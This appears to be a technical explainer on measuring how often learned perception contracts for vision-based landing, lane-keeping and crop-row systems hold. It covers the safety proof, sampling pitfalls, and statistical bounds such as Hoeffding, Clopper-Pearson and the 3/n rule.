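# Measuring how often learned perception contracts hold on held-out, shifted and real-world data

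## What a perception contract claims and what conformance means

A perception contract is a specification for the part of an autonomous vehicle that estimates where the vehicle is from camera images. Cars, drones and experimental landing systems increasingly use neural networks for this, and a controller then steers using the estimates. Engineers can write down the controller and the physics of the vehicle and analyse both with established mathematics, but they have no comparable description of what the neural network should return for every possible image.

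A perception contract is a function that assigns a set of permitted estimates to each true state of the vehicle. Its designers choose the sets so that the vehicle provably stays safe if every estimate falls inside the set for its state. Whether the vehicle is actually safe then depends on how often the perception system's estimates fall outside these sets, which has to be measured.

Most of the early work comes from Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li et al., 2022) built such functions for a lane-keeping car and a crop-row robot. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh et al., 2023) introduced the name "perception contract". *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) applied the idea to a vision-based landing system,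 which is the running example from here on.

### The landing system as a closed loop

The aircraft in this example must land using a front camera at an airport without an instrument landing system. Its state x is its three position coordinates, yaw, pitch and speed. The reference approach starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and follows a 3-degree descent at 10 m/s. The safety requirement R is a sequence of shrinking boxes around this path, and an aircraft that leaves them must abandon the approach. Li and colleagues simulated the aircraft and its surroundings but ran the actual perception code.

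One time step goes as follows.

1. The camera produces an image s(x, e), which depends on the state x and on the environment e. Here e stands for two numbers, the intensity of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.
2. The perception pipeline h turns the image into an output y, an estimate of position, yaw and pitch. A neural network called U-Net finds keypoints on the runway, and the perspective-n-point algorithm computes the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) from them.
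3. The controller g turns y into a command u: yaw rate, pitch rate and acceleration.
4. The dynamics f move the aircraft to its next state.

Put together, the loop is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(s(xₜ, e)))).

The perspective-n-point step uses the known real-world coordinates of the keypoints. It searches for the pose at which a camera model would project those points closest to where the network found them in the image. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use the same two stages and note that at low altitude the computed pose becomes sensitive to small errors in the keypoints. An error bound that ignores the state would therefore be too loose in one part of the approach or too tight in another. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) also uses this design, estimating an aircraft's position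 from detected runway corners.

In the Illinois papers, the environment e stays constant during a run, so the light stays bad throughout a landing that begins in bad light. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) instead models the environment as a probability distribution, and the loop draws a new condition from it at every step.

### The two conditions

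Given a region of states and an environment set (a range of light and sun angles), a perception contract is a map M that assigns each state x a set M(x) of outputs and satisfies two conditions.

- **Conformance:** for every state x in the region and every environment e in the environment set, the output h(s(x, e)) lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if perception may return any value in M(x) at every step, however unfavourable, the closed loop still meets the requirement R from every initial state.

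As an invented example, suppose the aircraft is 60 m above the runway and M permits height estimates between 54 m and 65 m there. Conformance means that the pipeline returns a height in that interval under every light condition in the environment set. Correctness means that the aircraft stays in its boxes whichever permitted height the controller receives at this step and at each later one.

Enlarging M(x) makes conformance easier to satisfy and correctness harder. If M(x) is the set of all possible outputs, every pipeline conforms but nothing useful follows about safety, while if it contains only the true value, correctness is as easy as it can be but almost every real output is a violation. Hsieh and colleagues make each set as large as correctness permits and then measure how many outputs fall inside it. Li and colleagues instead size the sets to hold a chosen share of the outputs and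 then check correctness. If the check fails, they divide the initial states and drop troublesome environments until it succeeds.

In both papers, M(x) is usually a ball in the space of outputs whose center and radius depend on the state. The center follows the pipeline's typical output, including any systematic bias, and the radius allows for the scatter around it.

### Why the two conditions together give safety

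Li and colleagues prove by induction over time steps that the real system meets R if M meets both conditions and the region on which M conforms contains every state the real system can reach.

Let Sₜ be the set of states that the loop could occupy at step t if perception could return any values from M. Correctness means that every Sₜ lies inside R. A real landing in one environment from the environment set passes through states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and the aim is to show that xₜ lies in Sₜ for every t.

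By induction, the real state xₜ lies in Sₜ at every step. The initial state x₀ lies in S₀ because S₀ contains every initial state. If xₜ lies in Sₜ, then by conformance the real output at xₜ lies in M(xₜ), and Sₜ₊₁ accounts for every output in M(xₜ). Both loops have the same controller and dynamics, so the real next state xₜ₊₁ lies in Sₜ₊₁. Since every Sₜ lies inside R, the landing never leaves R.

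The inductive step uses conformance once per time step, at the aircraft's actual state. Li and colleagues collected about 30,000 outputs from 30 simulated landings, or roughly 1,000 per landing, so the proof for a single landing relies on about 1,000 outputs all being inside their sets. If output 400 falls outside its set, state 401 may lie outside S₄₀₁, and the proof no longer covers the rest of the landing, even if all later outputs conform. The aircraft may well still land safely, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for safety.

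This requirement seems circular, because the contract must conform on a region that contains the real system's reachable states, and those states are what a safety analysis is trying to find. Li and colleagues reply that the region can be very crude, such as a large block of airspace around the approach, and that the contract then confines the aircraft to a much smaller part of it.

The induction itself offers a second solution, because it has already shown that xₜ is in Sₜ before it uses conformance at xₜ. The region therefore only needs to contain the sets Sₜ, which software can over-approximate from M, g and f without any images. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), a paper on adaptive cruise control, builds this into the definition. It requires conformance on a safe set R, and it requires that from any state x in R, every output in M(x) lead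 to a next state in R. A vehicle that starts in R then never leaves the region where the contract has to conform.

If the region is larger than necessary, the contract has to conform at states no landing will reach, and test samples spread over the whole region will partly measure performance at those states.

### Why only correctness has a proof

Correctness involves M, the controller and the dynamics, which are all formulas or code, and M is deliberately simple. For the landing system, Li and colleagues checked correctness with Verse, a software library that over-approximates the states a system can reach. For their lane-keeping car, Hsieh and colleagues inserted the contract into the controller's C code and confirmed correctness with CBMC, a program-verification tool. Such a check covers all values in M(x) at once.

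Conformance involves the camera, so proving it for the landing system would require defining the set of all images that a camera can take of a runway from a given pose in given light, including any tyre marks, puddles and lens flare. Astorga and colleagues say that no formal specification exists of which images correspond to which true state, so the perception half can only be tested. Hsieh and colleagues add that engineers may not know all the environmental factors that influence an image, or how those factors influence it. Scale was also an obstacle. As of 2022, the largest image input that Hsieh and colleagues knew of in a comparable closed-loop verification was 16 × 16 pixels in black and white, while their own lane detector took color images of 512 × 256.

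Formal descriptions of images have improved since then. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) derives bounds on every pixel for simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes all the images a moving camera could see in a scene made of Gaussian splats, small translucent blobs fitted to photographs, and handles scenes with more than 750,000 of them. But both describe images of a scene model, and Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, object that physics-based sensor models miss much of the irregularity of real sensing, such as stray lidar reflections. They add that it is still in question whether learned image generators are valid stand-ins for the real environment.

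The closest to an exception is work on flat objects of known shape, such as runway markings. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) compute the ideal image of such an object from the camera's geometry and train a pose estimator with a proven error bound. The bound holds while the object is fully in view, the pose stays within a bounded region, and the black-and-white image differs from the ideal one by no more than a fixed amount of pixel noise. In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) also certify a pose from one camera image and a known target geometry.

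For runway markings this is real progress, since a noise budget is a far more concrete assumption than "the network works in this light". But only data can show whether a real camera on a wet morning stays within the budget. Other recent guarantees depend on similar assumptions. The safety guarantee in *VISION-SLS* (2026), a method for vision-based control, holds given a valid upper bound on the perception error.

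### From every state to an average

Since nobody can check every state and environment, researchers replace conformance by a quantity that they can estimate. Let D be the sampling distribution, a probability distribution over states and environments. The conformance rate is

p = E₍ₓ,ₑ₎∼D [ 1{h(s(x, e)) ∈ M(x)} ],

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the output lies in its set and 0 if it does not. The expectation of such an indicator is a probability, so p is the chance that the output conforms for a state and environment drawn at random from D. Li and colleagues treat the pipeline as deterministic (the same state in the same environment always yields the same output), which means that all the randomness comes from the draw. The violation rate is 1 − p. Hsieh and colleagues call p the "precision" of the contract, and "coverage" is also common. The fraction of conforming outputs in a finite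 labeled sample, the empirical conformance, serves as an estimate of p.

The theorem requires a statement about all states and environments, whereas p is an average over them. Full conformance implies p = 1 for every distribution on the region, but p = 1 under D rules out only violations that have positive probability under D. A p slightly below 1 can result from very different patterns of failure.

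In the landing system, the same value of p can describe very different patterns of violations. Li and colleagues found that glare kept the pipeline from detecting the keypoints when ambient light was between 0.95 and 1.1 on their scale and the sun was between 0.25 and 0.4 radians from the runway direction. They removed this patch of conditions from the environment set. Suppose they had left it in, that every output there fell outside its set, and that all other outputs conformed. The patch makes up about 3% of the range of light and sun angles they studied, so uniform sampling would give p ≈ 0.97. Because the light stays constant during a run, about 97 landings in 100 would have no violations, and every output in the other three would be a violation. If the same 3% of violations were spread evenly over all landings, p would be unchanged, but each landing would have about 30 violations among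 its 1,000 outputs, and practically no landing would satisfy the premise of the theorem.

The rate p also depends on D. Sampling more often in glare lowers p, and sampling more often near the nominal light raises it, even if the pipeline and contract don't change. Hsieh and colleagues therefore warn against treating p as a probability that the system is safe, unless something is known about how D relates to the states and environments the system encounters in use.

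### Inverse contracts

Some published rates are for inverse perception contracts instead. A perception contract starts from the true state and bounds the output, which suits a proof made in advance. In flight the true state is unknown, so the aircraft cannot evaluate M(x). *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) therefore reverses the map. In its experiment, a quadcopter got its own state from a motion-capture system and used a camera to estimate the position of a landing pad. The inverse contract takes the quadcopter's state and the perceived pad position and returns an ellipsoid meant to contain the true pad position. The contract's error, the probability that the true position lies outside the ellipsoid, was below 0.2% on the test set.

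If the inverse were exact, the rate would be the same whether it was measured on the contract or on its inverse. Miao and colleagues define the preimage M⁻¹(y) as the set of states x for which M(x) contains y, so the true state is in M⁻¹(y) exactly when the output is in M(x), and the two events are equally likely under the same D. But the inverse maps in use are learned from data, not derived from a contract that has been proved correct. Sun and colleagues train a neural network directly on pairs of estimates and true values, and Miao and colleagues learn their preimage because computing it from M is too complex. So an error of 0.2% for a learned inverse is no evidence that outputs stay inside the sets M(x) that a safety proof of the kind above depends on.

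## How the violation rate is computed from labeled samples

To estimate a violation rate, a tester needs a finished contract M, the perception system, and a set of images with known true states. The tester draws n pairs of a state xᵢ and an environment eᵢ from the sampling distribution D, obtains an image for each pair, runs perception on it to get an output yᵢ, and checks whether yᵢ lies in M(xᵢ). The empirical conformance is then

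p̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1{yᵢ ∈ M(xᵢ)},

and the estimated violation rate is 1 − p̂. If 9,500 of 10,000 outputs lie in their sets, the estimated violation rate is 5%.

The counting is easy. The choices made before it can move the result by several percentage points, and sometimes by much more.

### Choosing the samples

In a simulator, the simplest choice of D is a uniform distribution. Hsieh and colleagues drew positions, headings, road types and lighting uniformly over the ranges they wanted to cover. Another option is to let the vehicle drive itself and record every state it passes through. This weights each state by how often the vehicle visits it, so a rare position at the edge of the lane counts less than the center, while uniform sampling weights them equally.

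Recorded runs also contain states a designer might not think to sample. If the estimates pull an aircraft left of its planned path, its camera photographs the runway from positions that are rare in a sample taken along that path. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) calls this a closed-loop distribution shift and faults earlier guarantees for ignoring it. More recently, Geng and colleagues collect their data from complete runs under the controller they later verify, so their sample includes the off-path states. A different controller would steer the vehicle through different states and would need new data.

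The samples must also be separate from those used to fit the contract. If a designer chose the radius of M so that 91% of certain images fall inside, counting those same images again will give about 91%, however the contract performs on other images. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a study of simulated aircraft taxiing, divides its images into 60% for training the neural network, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. With video, each run should be kept within a single set. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a test frame is hardly a new sample if its neighbor was used to fit the contract.

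### Obtaining the true states

A simulator places the camera itself, so the true state is known exactly. Hsieh et al., Li et al. and Astorga et al. measured their rates on simulated images. On a real vehicle, a separate instrument has to measure the true state. Hsieh et al. suggest an accurate sensor such as GPS and expect the cost to be higher. Astorga et al. note that checking outputs against a contract during real driving requires special environments with enough position sensors.

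Many test sites lack such sensors. *FalconWing* (2025) reports ten real landings of a small fixed-wing drone in an indoor arena without motion capture. The experimenters coated the drone's landing gear with powder and measured the marks it left on the runway to find where it touched down. This gives one true position per landing but none for the images taken in the air, so it can't be used to compute a conformance rate for the approach.

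When a reference instrument is used, its errors affect the violation count. Suppose M permits height estimates within 0.5 m of the truth and the instrument errs by up to 0.4 m. An estimate that is 0.3 m off can then appear 0.7 m off and count as a violation, while one that is 0.8 m off can appear 0.4 m off and pass. If the contract's sets are not much larger than the instrument's error, the violation rate reflects the instrument's errors about as much as the camera's.

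Labels can also be inaccurate if the image and the recorded position are not synchronized. The landing aircraft in Li and colleagues' study flies at 10 m/s. On a real aircraft at that speed, a 0.1-second delay between the two would shift the label by 1 m along the approach, but only about 5 cm in height.

A constant delay is harder to notice if it affects both the fitting data and the test data. The regression that fits the center of M then shifts the center by the missing meter, as if the offset were a bias of the pipeline. The test outputs cluster around the shifted center, so the measured conformance stays high. But the safety proof evaluates M at the aircraft's actual state, where the sets are a meter away from the outputs. More test data with the same delay would not reveal this error, so the tester has to check the clocks separately.

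### Frames without an output

Some images yield no estimate, such as those where glare hides the runway's keypoints. In Miao and colleagues' cruise-control simulations, the detector missed a vehicle in one of the bad-weather scenes.

A tester can drop frames that yield no estimate or count them as violations. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 frames yield no estimate, and that 9,506 of the remaining 9,700 outputs lie in their sets. Conformance is 98.0% if the tester drops the 300 frames and 95.1% if the tester counts them as violations, which raises the violation rate from 2.0% to 4.9%. Li and colleagues do not say how they treated frames without keypoints.

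The induction that makes a contract useful needs a conforming output at every time step, so excluding frames that have no output is hard to defend. The controller must still act at those time steps. If it reuses the last estimate or extrapolates from it, the value to test against M(x) is the one the controller received. If it has no such fallback, the frame counts as a violation.

Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each detection and discard those below a threshold. If the tester drops frames with no detections, raising this threshold can lower the measured violation rate because it removes doubtful outputs from the count. In some systems, a missed object is equivalent to a wrong estimate. For example, a cruise controller that receives no leading vehicle may treat the road as open, which amounts to greatly overestimating the distance to the vehicle ahead.

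Pipelines with memory are harder to test because their output depends on earlier images as well as the current one. Li and colleagues' second case study is a racing drone that estimates its position with a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps many candidate positions and discards those that disagree with each new image. The same state in the same fog can produce different outputs depending on how the drone got there, so a test on isolated images would not measure how the pipeline behaves in flight.

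### Testing whether an output lies in its set

Most perception systems return several numbers, and the contract may restrict them jointly. Suppose the landing pipeline's five outputs (three position coordinates, yaw and pitch) each lie in their permitted interval on 98% of images. All five could then lie in their intervals on anywhere from 90% to 98% of images, or on 90.4% if the errors were independent. Using the 2% violation rate of a single output as the rate for the whole contract would therefore miss up to four fifths of the violations.

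Whether an output counts as a violation also depends on the shape of the set. Hsieh and colleagues use a ball, so an output passes if its Euclidean distance from the ball's center is at most the radius. With a radius of 1, an output that is off by 0.8 in each of two coordinates is 1.13 from the center and fails, although each coordinate alone is within 1. Their lane-keeping contract also combines meters and radians in this calculation, so 0.1 m of distance error counts as much as 0.1 radians (nearly 6 degrees) of heading error.

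Astorga and colleagues use decision trees instead of balls. One of their published contracts shows how closely the outputs can depend on each other. It applies when a car is y = 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the lane's center line and its heading θ is between −0.16 and −0.10 radians, so the car points back toward the line. Perception returns d, an estimate of −y, and ψ, an estimate of −θ. The test has two branches.

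- If y + θ + d + ψ is at least 0.163, the output is in the set only if y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415.
- Otherwise the output is in the set if θ + ψ < 0.132.

Suppose a car is at y = 0.9 and θ = −0.13. If perception returns d = −0.85 and ψ = 0.20, the sum in the first line is 0.12, so the second line applies, and the output passes because θ + ψ = 0.07. If perception returns d = −0.80 with the same ψ, the sum is 0.17, so the first line applies, and the output fails because y + θ − ψ = 0.57. The extra 5 cm of distance error turns a conforming output into a violation, and a test of the heading alone could not detect this because ψ is the same in both cases.

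The test should always check whether an output lies in the exact set used in the correctness proof. If the proof shows safety for a ball but the test accepts any output in the surrounding box, the measured violation rate is for a looser contract, which may not have a proof.

### Why a rate needs a size beside it

A contract that permits every output has no violations, so a violation rate means little without the size of the sets of permitted outputs and the result of the correctness check.

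Suppose a pipeline's height estimates are within 1 m of the truth in 80% of images, within 3 m in 95%, and within 10 m in 99.9%, and that the correctness check succeeds for a radius of up to 4 m. All three rates are accurate, but the 99.9% rate can't support a safety claim because the check fails at 10 m. The designer can use the 95% rate, or measure the rate at exactly 4 m, which will be a little higher.

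Very large sets are sometimes legitimate. The algorithm of Hsieh and colleagues finds the output nearest the center of the ball that would make the controller break its requirement, and sets the radius just below that distance. If no such output exists for some group of states, the algorithm sets the radius to infinity. Every output then conforms, and correctness still holds because the controller is safe in those states whatever the camera returns. If the center is itself an unsafe output, the algorithm returns an empty set and the conformance is zero by definition. Conformance can therefore be 100% for one group of states and 0% for another even when perception is equally good in both.

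A contract's size can be measured as the radius of permitted error at each state, in meters or degrees, or as the size of the resulting reachable set. Geng and colleagues compare methods by their reachable sets, which show how far the permitted errors can move the vehicle over a whole run.

The environment set has to be reported as well. Li and colleagues collected 80,000 landing samples and fitted a contract to them, then repeatedly removed the light conditions with the largest errors and refitted it. Conformance on the remaining samples rose from 85.9% to 87.5% after three rounds, with 71,215 samples left, and to 89.1% after six, with 62,638 left. The sets M(x) also became smaller. The perception system was the same throughout, so both improvements came from removing more than a fifth of the samples and refitting the contract. The remaining samples are not held-out data either, because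 Li and colleagues used errors in these samples to choose which conditions to remove.

### Two rates for the same contract

Li and colleagues measured conformance twice in each of their case studies, on the fitting sample and on simulated flights. For the landing system, 92.4% of about 40,000 outputs in the fitting sample lay inside the contract. They also simulated 30 landings, which began in random states and random conditions from the environment set. Of the roughly 30,000 outputs from these landings, 29,590 (98.6%) lay inside the same contract. For the racing drone, 72.4% of outputs in the fitting sample and 93.6% of outputs from 20 simulated flights lay inside the contract.

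The violation rate was 7.6% or 1.4% for the landing contract and 27.6% or 6.4% for the drone contract. Li and colleagues attribute the landing result to the different sampling distribution and conclude that conformance can be better under realistic distributions. This explanation is plausible for the landing system because a controlled aircraft stays near its planned path, while the fitting sample covers a wider region. But the two figures also differ in other ways.

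The fitting figures are largely a design choice. The method uses quantile regression to fit the radius as a function of the state that lies above a chosen fraction of the observed errors. For the landing system, Li and colleagues wanted a true conformance of at least 90% and added a margin of one point for sampling error, so they aimed for 91% and got 92.4%. For the drone, whose perception they describe as highly sensitive, they aimed for 72% and got 72.4%. If they had aimed for 85%, its fitting figure would have been about 85%, with larger sets. The 72.4% is therefore weak evidence of how good the drone's perception is. The 93.6% from the flights is a real measurement of conformance, because they did not fit the contract to those outputs.

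A fitted model matches its own data best, so contracts normally hold less often on fresh data. Here they held more often on the fresh data, so overfitting cannot explain the gap and may have made it smaller.

The sampling explanation fits the drone case less well. Li and colleagues took the drone's fitting samples along the planned path because the states there resemble those it meets in flight. The fitting and flight states should therefore be more alike than in the landing study, yet the gap is 21 points instead of 6. The particle filter may explain some of this. Li and colleagues say its accuracy can improve as it accumulates images, so its outputs may have been better in continuous flight than in the fitting data. The flights also include only 20 draws of fog and light, which may have been easier than average. The published figures do not separate these effects. A new sample drawn the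 same way as the fitting sample would show how much of the gap is due to fitting, and comparing that sample with the flights would show how much is due to the states, the weather and the filter's accumulation of images.

The 30,000 landing outputs come from 30 independent landings, each with one light condition and about 1,000 successive images that resemble each other. The sample therefore contains far fewer than 30,000 independent tests, which limits confidence in the rate. Li and colleagues do not give the count per landing, so the roughly 410 violations could be spread evenly, at about 14 per landing, or could all come from one landing, where they would be fewer than half of the outputs. The fraction of landings without any violation could be anything from zero to 29 in 30.

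Counting runs instead of outputs removes this ambiguity. Geng and colleagues divide the states into regions and record the largest perception error in each region for each run. A run violates the bound for a region if that largest error exceeds it, however often the bound was exceeded. This matches the safety proof better, since the proof for a run fails at the first violation. However, a run of a thousand images then yields only one observation per region.

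### How the mix of states changes the total

Most of the difference between two rates can come from nothing more than the proportions in which a sample contains easy and difficult states. Suppose a landing contract has a violation rate of 1% up to the last 230 m of the 2.3 km approach and 10% after that. If w is the share of samples from the last 230 m, the total violation rate is

(1 − w) · 1% + w · 10%.

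| Share of samples from the last 230 m | Total violation rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

An aircraft at constant speed spends a tenth of the approach in the last 230 m, so images from recorded landings would give a violation rate of 1.9%. A tester who takes half the images from that stretch, perhaps because errors near the ground are more dangerous, would get 5.5% for the same contract and cameras.

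Comparing violation rates can rank contracts in the wrong order. Suppose a second contract is worse than the first in both parts of the approach, with violation rates of 2% and 12%. If its developers test it on recorded landings, they get 0.9 · 2% + 0.1 · 12% = 3.0%, which looks better than the first contract's 5.5%.

If a study reports the violation rate for each region separately, a reader can compute the total for any other mix of regions, as long as the rate within each region stays the same. A reader can't do this from a single total, or see where the violations happen. For the safety of a landing, knowing that the rate is 10% in the last 230 m is much more useful than knowing that it is 1.9% overall.

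### Precision region by region

Perception errors vary a great deal with the state. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) and the later, extended work of Geng and colleagues both start from this observation. For example, Geng and colleagues note that camera images blur at high speed and lidar beams reflect away at particular angles.

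In 2022, Hsieh and colleagues measured conformance region by region and called it "precision". Their lane-keeping car may be up to 1.2 m from the center of the lane and point up to 15 degrees away from the lane's direction. They divided these ranges into 8 distance intervals and 5, 10 or 20 heading intervals, which gives grids of 40, 80 and 160 cells. For each cell, they fitted a separate ball, drew states and environments uniformly, and tested at least 300 images, so the finest grid needed at least 48,000 images.

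The second system is a robot that drives between rows of crops. The range covered positions up to 0.228 m to either side of the middle and headings up to 30 degrees in either direction, divided into grids of 25, 100 and 400 cells. The images came from simulated fields of corn and tobacco at several growth stages.

Hsieh and colleagues published the results as heatmaps, in which darker green means higher precision and white means precision near zero. On the finest lane-keeping grid, several cells exceeded 90% and others were white. Some of the white cells were in the corners of the map, where the car is far from the center and points further away from it. Low precision is expected there because little room for error remains. But white cells also clustered around the middle of the map, where the car is centered and parallel to the lane. The crop robot's maps also had a white band through the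 middle.

In the middle of the lane, the contract allows only nearly perfect estimates, even though the car is in no danger there. Hsieh and colleagues built the contract from the requirement that the car's tracking error, which combines distance from the center and heading error, never increase from one step to the next. This is stricter than requiring the car to stay in its lane. A car that is 2 cm right of the center has almost no tracking error. If perception is wrong by 5 cm and places the car 3 cm to the left, the controller steers right and the error grows. To exclude such estimates, the ball of allowed estimates has to shrink to a radius of almost zero. If the pipeline also has a slight bias, the center of the ball may itself violate the requirement, in which case the set of allowed estimates is empty and the precision is zero.

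Hsieh and colleagues tested this explanation by requiring only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit of 1.27. The white cells in the middle disappeared, while those in the corners remained. They also tried other definitions of the tracking error. When only the distance from the center counted, the white cells formed a band along the center line, and when distance and heading could cancel each other out, the band ran diagonally across the map. The neural network was the same in all these tests, so the low precision in the middle came from an unnecessarily strict contract, and the low precision in the corners is more worrying.

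An average over the grid would have counted failures in the safest states as heavily as failures at the edge of the lane. It would also have improved when the requirement changed, even with no improvement where the car is at risk.

Smaller cells also raised the precision. The regression can follow the pipeline's bias more closely over a small range of states. The radius has to suit the worst state in the cell, so when a large cell is split, the parts without that state can have larger radii. Precision also rose when the test set had fewer kinds of road. A precision is therefore specific to its grid, requirement and sampling distribution.

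Finer grids need more data, and some cells may get none. A car under control rarely visits every combination of distance and heading, so recorded runs leave gaps that uniform sampling in a simulator does not. Geng and colleagues merge an empty region with a neighboring one and apply the neighbor's error bound to both. The reachability analysis can then continue, but no observations support the bound in the empty region.

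### Testing on images from closed-loop runs

Astorga and colleagues fitted their decision-tree contracts to 24,144 uniformly sampled outputs for the lane-keeping car and 7,733 for the crop robot. They tested the contracts on new images from simulated driving. The car's test set had at least 320,000 outputs, from 800 runs of 20 seconds with at least 400 outputs each. The robot's had more than 80,000, from 400 runs of 10 seconds with over 200 outputs each.

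They also report a "precision", which is the share of outputs that the contract classifies correctly. An output is classified correctly if it is inside the contract and harmless, or outside it and harmful. They counted an output as harmful if it would lead the controller to break the requirement. Hsieh and colleagues use "precision" for a different quantity.

The precision is never lower than the conformance rate and can be far higher. A correct contract contains only harmless outputs. Apart from numerical errors, every harmful output therefore lies outside the contract and counts toward the precision, even though it is a violation. The conformance rate is thus the precision minus the share of harmful outputs. For example, if 40 of 100 outputs are harmful and 55 of the other 60 lie inside the contract, the precision is 95% and the conformance rate is 55%.

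The table gives the results. A region is "safe" if every output in its fitting data was harmless, and "unsafe" otherwise. The strict requirement forbids any increase in tracking error, and the relaxed one permits increases below a threshold. Some contracts use only the errors in distance and heading, while others use the true and estimated values separately.

| System and requirement | Contract uses | Precision, safe regions | Precision, unsafe regions |
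|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, strict | errors only | 90.44% | 90.72% |
| Lane keeping, strict | true and estimated values | 91.58% | 53.58% |
| Lane keeping, relaxed | errors only | 99.91% | 79.59% |
| Lane keeping, relaxed | true and estimated values | 99.89% | 88.57% |
| Crop rows, relaxed | errors only | 100.0% | 83.33% |
| Crop rows, relaxed | true and estimated values | 100.0% | 99.49% |

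In the safe regions, where harmful outputs should be rare, the precision is probably close to the conformance rate. With the relaxed requirement, this suggests a violation rate of around 0.1% for the car on new images, which is very good. In the unsafe regions, the conformance rate could be well below the figures in the table, and Astorga and colleagues do not publish the share of harmful outputs needed to calculate it.

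For the car with the relaxed requirement, they also tested the contracts on a uniform sample. In the safe regions the choice of sample made little difference, with average precisions of 99.90% and 99.89% for the two types of contract on the uniform sample. In the unsafe regions the uniform sample gave averages of 96.40% and 96.61%, compared with 79.59% and 88.57% in closed-loop driving. These averages weight every region equally, while the closed-loop figures weight every output equally, so the comparison is rough. Still, the landing and drone contracts did better in closed-loop runs than on their fitting samples, while here closed-loop driving gave the worse result, so contracts don't always do better in realistic runs.

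In the same experiment, Astorga and colleagues also ran the earlier method of Hsieh and colleagues on 40 regions with the relaxed requirement. They fitted the ball-shaped contracts on one road type and tested them on three. Precision, the share of test outputs that lay inside the contract, averaged 96.44% over the safe regions and was 71.41% in the worst of them. Over the unsafe regions it averaged 56.83% and was 0% in the worst.

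## How much confidence a measured rate carries

A violation rate measured on a sample differs from the true rate by chance. A statistical bound limits how far the true conformance rate p is likely to lie below the measured rate p̂. The tester chooses an error probability δ, such as 5%, and calculates a lower limit for p using a method that gives a correct limit in at least 95% of repeated tests.

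### Hoeffding's bound

Hsieh and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use Hoeffding's inequality. If a tester draws n independent samples and checks them against a contract that was fixed beforehand, then with probability at least 1 − δ

p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Let Zᵢ be 1 if output i lies in its set and 0 otherwise. Each Zᵢ has mean p, and p̂ is the average of the Zᵢ. We want to bound the probability that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more.

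1. For any s > 0, this happens exactly when exp(s · Σᵢ(Zᵢ − p)) is at least exp(snε). By Markov's inequality, the probability is at most exp(−snε) · E[exp(s · Σᵢ(Zᵢ − p))].
2. Because the samples are independent, this expectation is the product of the n expectations E[exp(s(Zᵢ − p))].
3. Each Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and has mean p, so each of these factors is at most exp(s²/8), a result known as Hoeffding's lemma.
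4. The probability is therefore at most exp(−snε + ns²/8). This is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. Solving for n instead gives the sample size needed for a chosen gap:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For the landing system, Li and colleagues wanted a gap of at most one percentage point at 99.9% confidence. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this takes n = 6.908 / 0.0002 ≈ 34,500 samples, which they rounded up to 40,000. For the racing drone, they accepted a gap of two points at 99% confidence, which takes about 5,760 samples.

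In this formula, halving the gap requires four times as many samples, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% requires only 2.3 times as many.

### The exact binomial bound

Hoeffding's bound uses only the fact that the Zᵢ lie between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the largest possible scatter, which occurs at p = 50%. Conformance rates are usually much closer to 100%, where the scatter is smaller. The Clopper-Pearson method takes advantage of this by using the binomial distribution itself.

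Suppose k of n outputs conform. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit is the conformance rate p at which k or more of the n outputs would conform with probability δ. Software computes it as the δ-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. The limit requires the same assumptions as Hoeffding's bound, and the table shows how much tighter it is when they hold.

| Sample | Confidence | Measured conformance | Hoeffding lower limit | Exact lower limit |
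|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 images in one region | 90% | 90% | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| 40,000 landing samples | 99.9% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| 30,000 samples without a violation | 95% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The sample size and confidence in the top row come from Hsieh and colleagues. For the landing system, an exact bound would have needed about 8,500 samples, instead of 34,500, to come within one percentage point of a measured rate of 91%.

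*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* divides the states into bins and calculates, for each bin, a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of every range of perception error. A model checker then uses the worst probabilities that these intervals permit. Bins with little data have wide intervals, so they contribute almost nothing to the proof. For example, if two of a bin's four samples show a certain error, the interval for that error at α = 5% runs from about 2% to 98%.

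### The 3/n rule

The proof for a single landing relies on about 1,000 conforming outputs, so even violation rates far below 1% matter. At such low rates, the choice of bound makes a very large difference.

Let q be the true violation rate. The probability that n independent samples contain no violation is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for q after a clean test is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

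(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

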